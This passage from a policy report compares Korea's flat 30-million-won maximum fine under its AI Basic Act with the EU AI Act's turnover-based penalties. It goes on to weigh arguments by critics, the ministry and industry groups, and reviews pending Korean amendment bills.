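The EU has also delayed part of its law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, the EU's rough equivalent of high-impact AI. It did so because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities, reasons similar to the Korean ministry's. In Korea, by contrast, the duties apply and the ministry is holding back the fines.

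| Conduct | EU maximum for a large company | When the EU rule applies | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned AI practices | €35 million or 7% | Since February 2025, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 | No bans |
| Not telling people they are dealing with an AI | €15 million or 3% | Since 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Not marking AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% | Since 2 August 2026 (2 December for machine-readable marks on older systems) | Same fine, but only for disobeying an order |
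| Breaking the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit | €15 million or 3% | From 2 December 2027 | Same fine, but only for disobeying an order |
| Breaking the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% | From 2 August 2028 | Same fine, but only for disobeying an order |

The EU AI Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the fines on developers of general-purpose models, according to the original timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* that the Commission's power to impose those fines began on 2 August 2026, the same day as the transparency duties.

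Most of the duties that carry the 3% maximum concern high-risk AI, so they don't apply yet. Today, an ordinary company that offers a chatbot would incur such a fine mainly by breaching the transparency duties, which are also the duties most like Korea's.

The EU can use daily penalties against repeated or continuing breaches, and Korea's Act has no equivalent. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If a company ignores one of its decisions, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of 1 trillion won, 5% of average daily turnover is about 137 million won. In Korea, a continuing breach normally leads to one fine of at most 30 million won.

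### The same breach at different sizes

Suppose companies of different sizes each run a chatbot that customers mistake for a person, without disclosing that it is an AI. The figures below use the EU's 3% maximum and assume that the three smallest companies count as small or medium-sized.

| Annual turnover | EU maximum | Korean maximum | Korean maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million won | 9 million won | 30 million won | 10% |
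| 1 billion won | 30 million won | 30 million won | 3% |
| 50 billion won | 1.5 billion won | 30 million won | 0.06% |
| 1 trillion won | 30 billion won | 30 million won | 0.003% |
| 100 trillion won | 3 trillion won | 30 million won | 0.00003% |

For the two largest companies, the percentage applies because 3% of turnover is more than the fixed sum of €15 million (roughly 26 billion won). A large company with turnover below about 900 billion won would face the fixed sum instead, which makes the gap with Korea's fine even wider than it would be at 3%.

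A flat maximum is therefore very mild for large companies and fairly harsh for tiny ones. In the extreme case of a start-up with investors but no revenue yet, the EU rule, read literally, sets the maximum fine at zero, because 3% of zero is lower than €15 million. Korea could still fine the same company up to 30 million won.

Actual fines may differ less than the maximums. EU authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and what the company gained. Fines for many first breaches will probably be far below 3% of turnover. But even 1% of the maximum for the company with 1 trillion won in turnover would be 300 million won, ten times the most that Korea could impose for the same breach.

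### The case that the fine is too low

Privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, one of the sharpest critics, calls 30 million won a "nominal sum" that does little to deter anyone. Min's opinion piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, discusses the draft Enforcement Decree of September 2025. Min thought other parts of the draft weakened the law further. The ministry added no new areas to the list of high-impact AI, and it set the computing threshold for very large systems ten times higher than the EU's. It also described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

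The draft let a company that builds on someone else's AI rely on measures the developer had already taken. This rule covers only the safety measures for high-impact AI, and only if the company doesn't significantly change how the system works, so Min goes too far in concluding that it frees most businesses from significant responsibility. An online shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website, for example, still has to tell customers that the chatbot is an AI.

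Min's main conclusion is that meaningful oversight of AI in Korea will have to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, the country's data protection law. The penalties support this. According to CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026), a newsletter on regulation, the law already allowed penalties of 3% of turnover, and an amendment that took effect on 11 September 2026 added a maximum of 10% for the worst cases. These are:

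- repeated serious violations within three years
- a single incident that affects at least 10 million people
- blatant disregard of an earlier corrective order

The last case is directly comparable, because Article 43 also allows a fine for disobeying a corrective order. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, the maximum would be 100 billion won under the data protection law and 30 million won under the AI Basic Act. Korean lawmakers are evidently willing to tie penalties to turnover, so the low maximum in Article 43 reflects a choice about AI rather than a general reluctance to punish companies.

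However, data protection law can't replace the AI Basic Act, because it applies only when a company mishandles personal data. A company could handle its customers' data lawfully and still let them believe that its chatbot is a person. Data protection law is more useful against a lender that feeds its scoring software information it had no right to use. Min is right that data protection law has the heavier penalties, but much of what the AI Basic Act requires falls outside it.

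Other laws also fill some of the gaps. Lee cites a sexual violence law that punishes making a sexually explicit deepfake for distribution with up to five years in prison and a fine of about 50 million won. An individual can therefore be fined more for one deepfake than a company can under Article 43 for disobeying an order to mark its videos. Korea also bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. But these laws mainly target the people who make or spread deepfakes, so they put less pressure on the companies that supply the tools.

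Korea and the EU may differ more in what they require of companies than in the size of their fines. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. Lee points out that the AI Basic Act would require only a label on such images.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools built for this purpose and general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Even if Korea raised its fine to the same level, a company could still comply with the AI Basic Act by labelling the image.

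### When 30 million won is enough

A fine deters a company when breaking the rule has a higher expected cost than obeying it. Deterrence depends less on turnover than it seems from the comparison with the EU.

Suppose it costs a company 1 million won to write an AI notice and add it to its chatbot. If the chance of a 30 million won fine is above about 3%, adding the notice is cheaper than risking the fine, even for a huge company. For companies that just haven't got round to adding one, the Korean fine could be enough to make them comply once the ministry starts to enforce it.

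Suppose a company makes an extra 500 million won in profit a year because customers buy more from its sales chatbot when they think it is a person. Even if the company were certain to be fined 30 million won, hiding that the chatbot is an AI would still be more profitable than disclosing it. If the fine were 30 billion won, about a 2% chance of being fined would make disclosure more profitable.

The safety measures for high-impact AI raise a similar problem. Staff to oversee a loan-screening system could easily cost hundreds of millions of won a year, but the ministry can fine the lender's software supplier at most 30 million won, and only after the supplier has disobeyed an order. A supplier that cared only about money would wait for the order, and might then ignore it.

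Lee likewise argues that the fine means little to medium-sized and large companies, and wants Korea to phase in enforcement with higher penalties. This argument is strongest when a company saves or earns a lot of money by breaking the rule, and much weaker when the violation is a sentence missing from the terms of service.

### The case for a low fine

The ministry wants to keep regulation to a minimum so that Korea's AI industry can grow. Lee reports that lawmakers describe 80–90% of the Act as promotion rather than restriction. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that in October 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, called the Korean law a reference for other countries. AWS has an interest in light regulation, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach protects users.

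The argument for minimum regulation depends on the assumption that larger fines would hold the industry back. This seems doubtful for the advance notice requirement, since a company can avoid a fine of any size by giving a one-sentence notice. The assumption is more convincing for high-impact AI, because if companies can't tell whether the rules cover their product, heavy fines would punish honest mistakes and some companies might decide not to launch. Clearer rules would weaken this argument considerably.

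Another defence of the low fine is that corrective orders matter more. An order specifies what a company must change, and most companies will probably obey, especially if they broke the rule by accident. But the penalty for disobeying an order is the same fine of up to 30 million won, so a company that isn't deterred by the fine has little reason in the Act itself to obey the order.

The fear of being known as a lawbreaker may deter companies more than the fine does. This pressure is greatest on well-known brands, which are often the large companies for which 30 million won is trivial. It has little effect on an obscure foreign company that sells a deepfake tool. It also works only if the public hears about the breach. The EU's AI Office must publish its decisions with the company's name and any penalty, but Article 43 contains no such requirement.

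Industry groups mostly object to the duties themselves. CCIA, a US trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry in its comments on the 2025 draft to:

- place the notice and labelling duties on the companies that offer services to the public, because developers often can't see how others use their models
- accept compliance with equivalent foreign rules
- drop or narrow the duty to publish risk management measures
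- protect companies that reasonably conclude their AI isn't high-impact while they wait for the ministry's answer

CCIA's complaints vary in strength. A developer whose model runs inside hundreds of other companies' products may not know what those products tell their users. But CCIA concedes that the Act's requirements for very large AI systems are "not onerous" and match what the industry already does voluntarily. It objects there to using computing power as a measure of risk, which it thinks would mostly affect American companies.

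The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the US think tank that Hwang Jeonga cited in parliament, goes further in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* and calls for removing all mandatory disclosure from Article 31. It argues that labels are easy to defeat and give people a false sense of security. It prefers voluntary standards for tracing where content comes from, and separate laws against specific harms. Removing the disclosure duties would eliminate one of the three grounds for a fine and leave the ministry no labelling duty to enforce by order.

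ITIF's argument is much stronger against watermarks than against the advance notice. Someone can strip a watermark from a picture, but that is no reason to let a company pass off its chatbot as a human. The notice also protects customers who have suffered no fraud or other specific harm but want to know whether they are talking to an AI.

None of this shows that 30 million won is the right amount. Even if a duty is too burdensome, the fine for breaking it can be too small, and a small fine is less likely to secure compliance when the duty is expensive to meet. ITIF itself proposes higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches and milder ones for minor or first-time breaches. It makes this proposal for Article 42, which punishes people who leak secrets, but the reasoning fits Article 43 better.

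The leniency of Korea's fine matters less for Korean companies that sell in Europe, because the EU can fine them under its own rules. An executive at the Korean company NewenAI told 이 and 남 that these companies will face a heavier compliance burden, but that complying could also make Korean AI more trusted and competitive abroad.

### What parliament may change

Parliament is considering changes to the duties that the fine enforces, but apparently not to the fine itself. 안 counted nine amendment bills in the summer of 2026. By 7 August, seven had gone to the responsible committee and the other two were open for public comment. None of the bills 안 describes would change the 30 million won maximum.

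Two bills would change the labelling duty. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party would exempt AI used only for simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours, so the ministry could order companies to add labels in fewer cases. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would divide the marking duty between developers and service companies, making it clearer whom the ministry should order to fix a missing mark. It would also partly address CCIA's complaint, though developers would still have to add machine-readable marks.

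A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would expose more companies to a fine. It would also classify AI as high-impact if it strongly influences job assignments, the allocation of work or personnel management. The ministry could then fine a company that sells such software to employers without giving them advance notice.

Other bills would add duties to address newer risks. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the government designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. If either bill passes without its own penalty or a change to the list of duties the ministry can enforce by order, companies could ignore the new duty without risking a fine under Article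 43.

An amendment passed in October 2026, but it concerns data. It requires government-funded projects to use a public data hub to share the AI training data they create, according to the Korean news agency Newspim.

If parliament wanted fines on the EU's scale, it would probably need a different kind of penalty, because Article 43 already sets the highest maximum that the government's guideline recommends for administrative fines. A penalty surcharge based on turnover, as in data protection law, would avoid this limit. Parliament could also copy the EU's lower maximum for small companies, so that a stricter law for large companies need not be harsher on start-ups.
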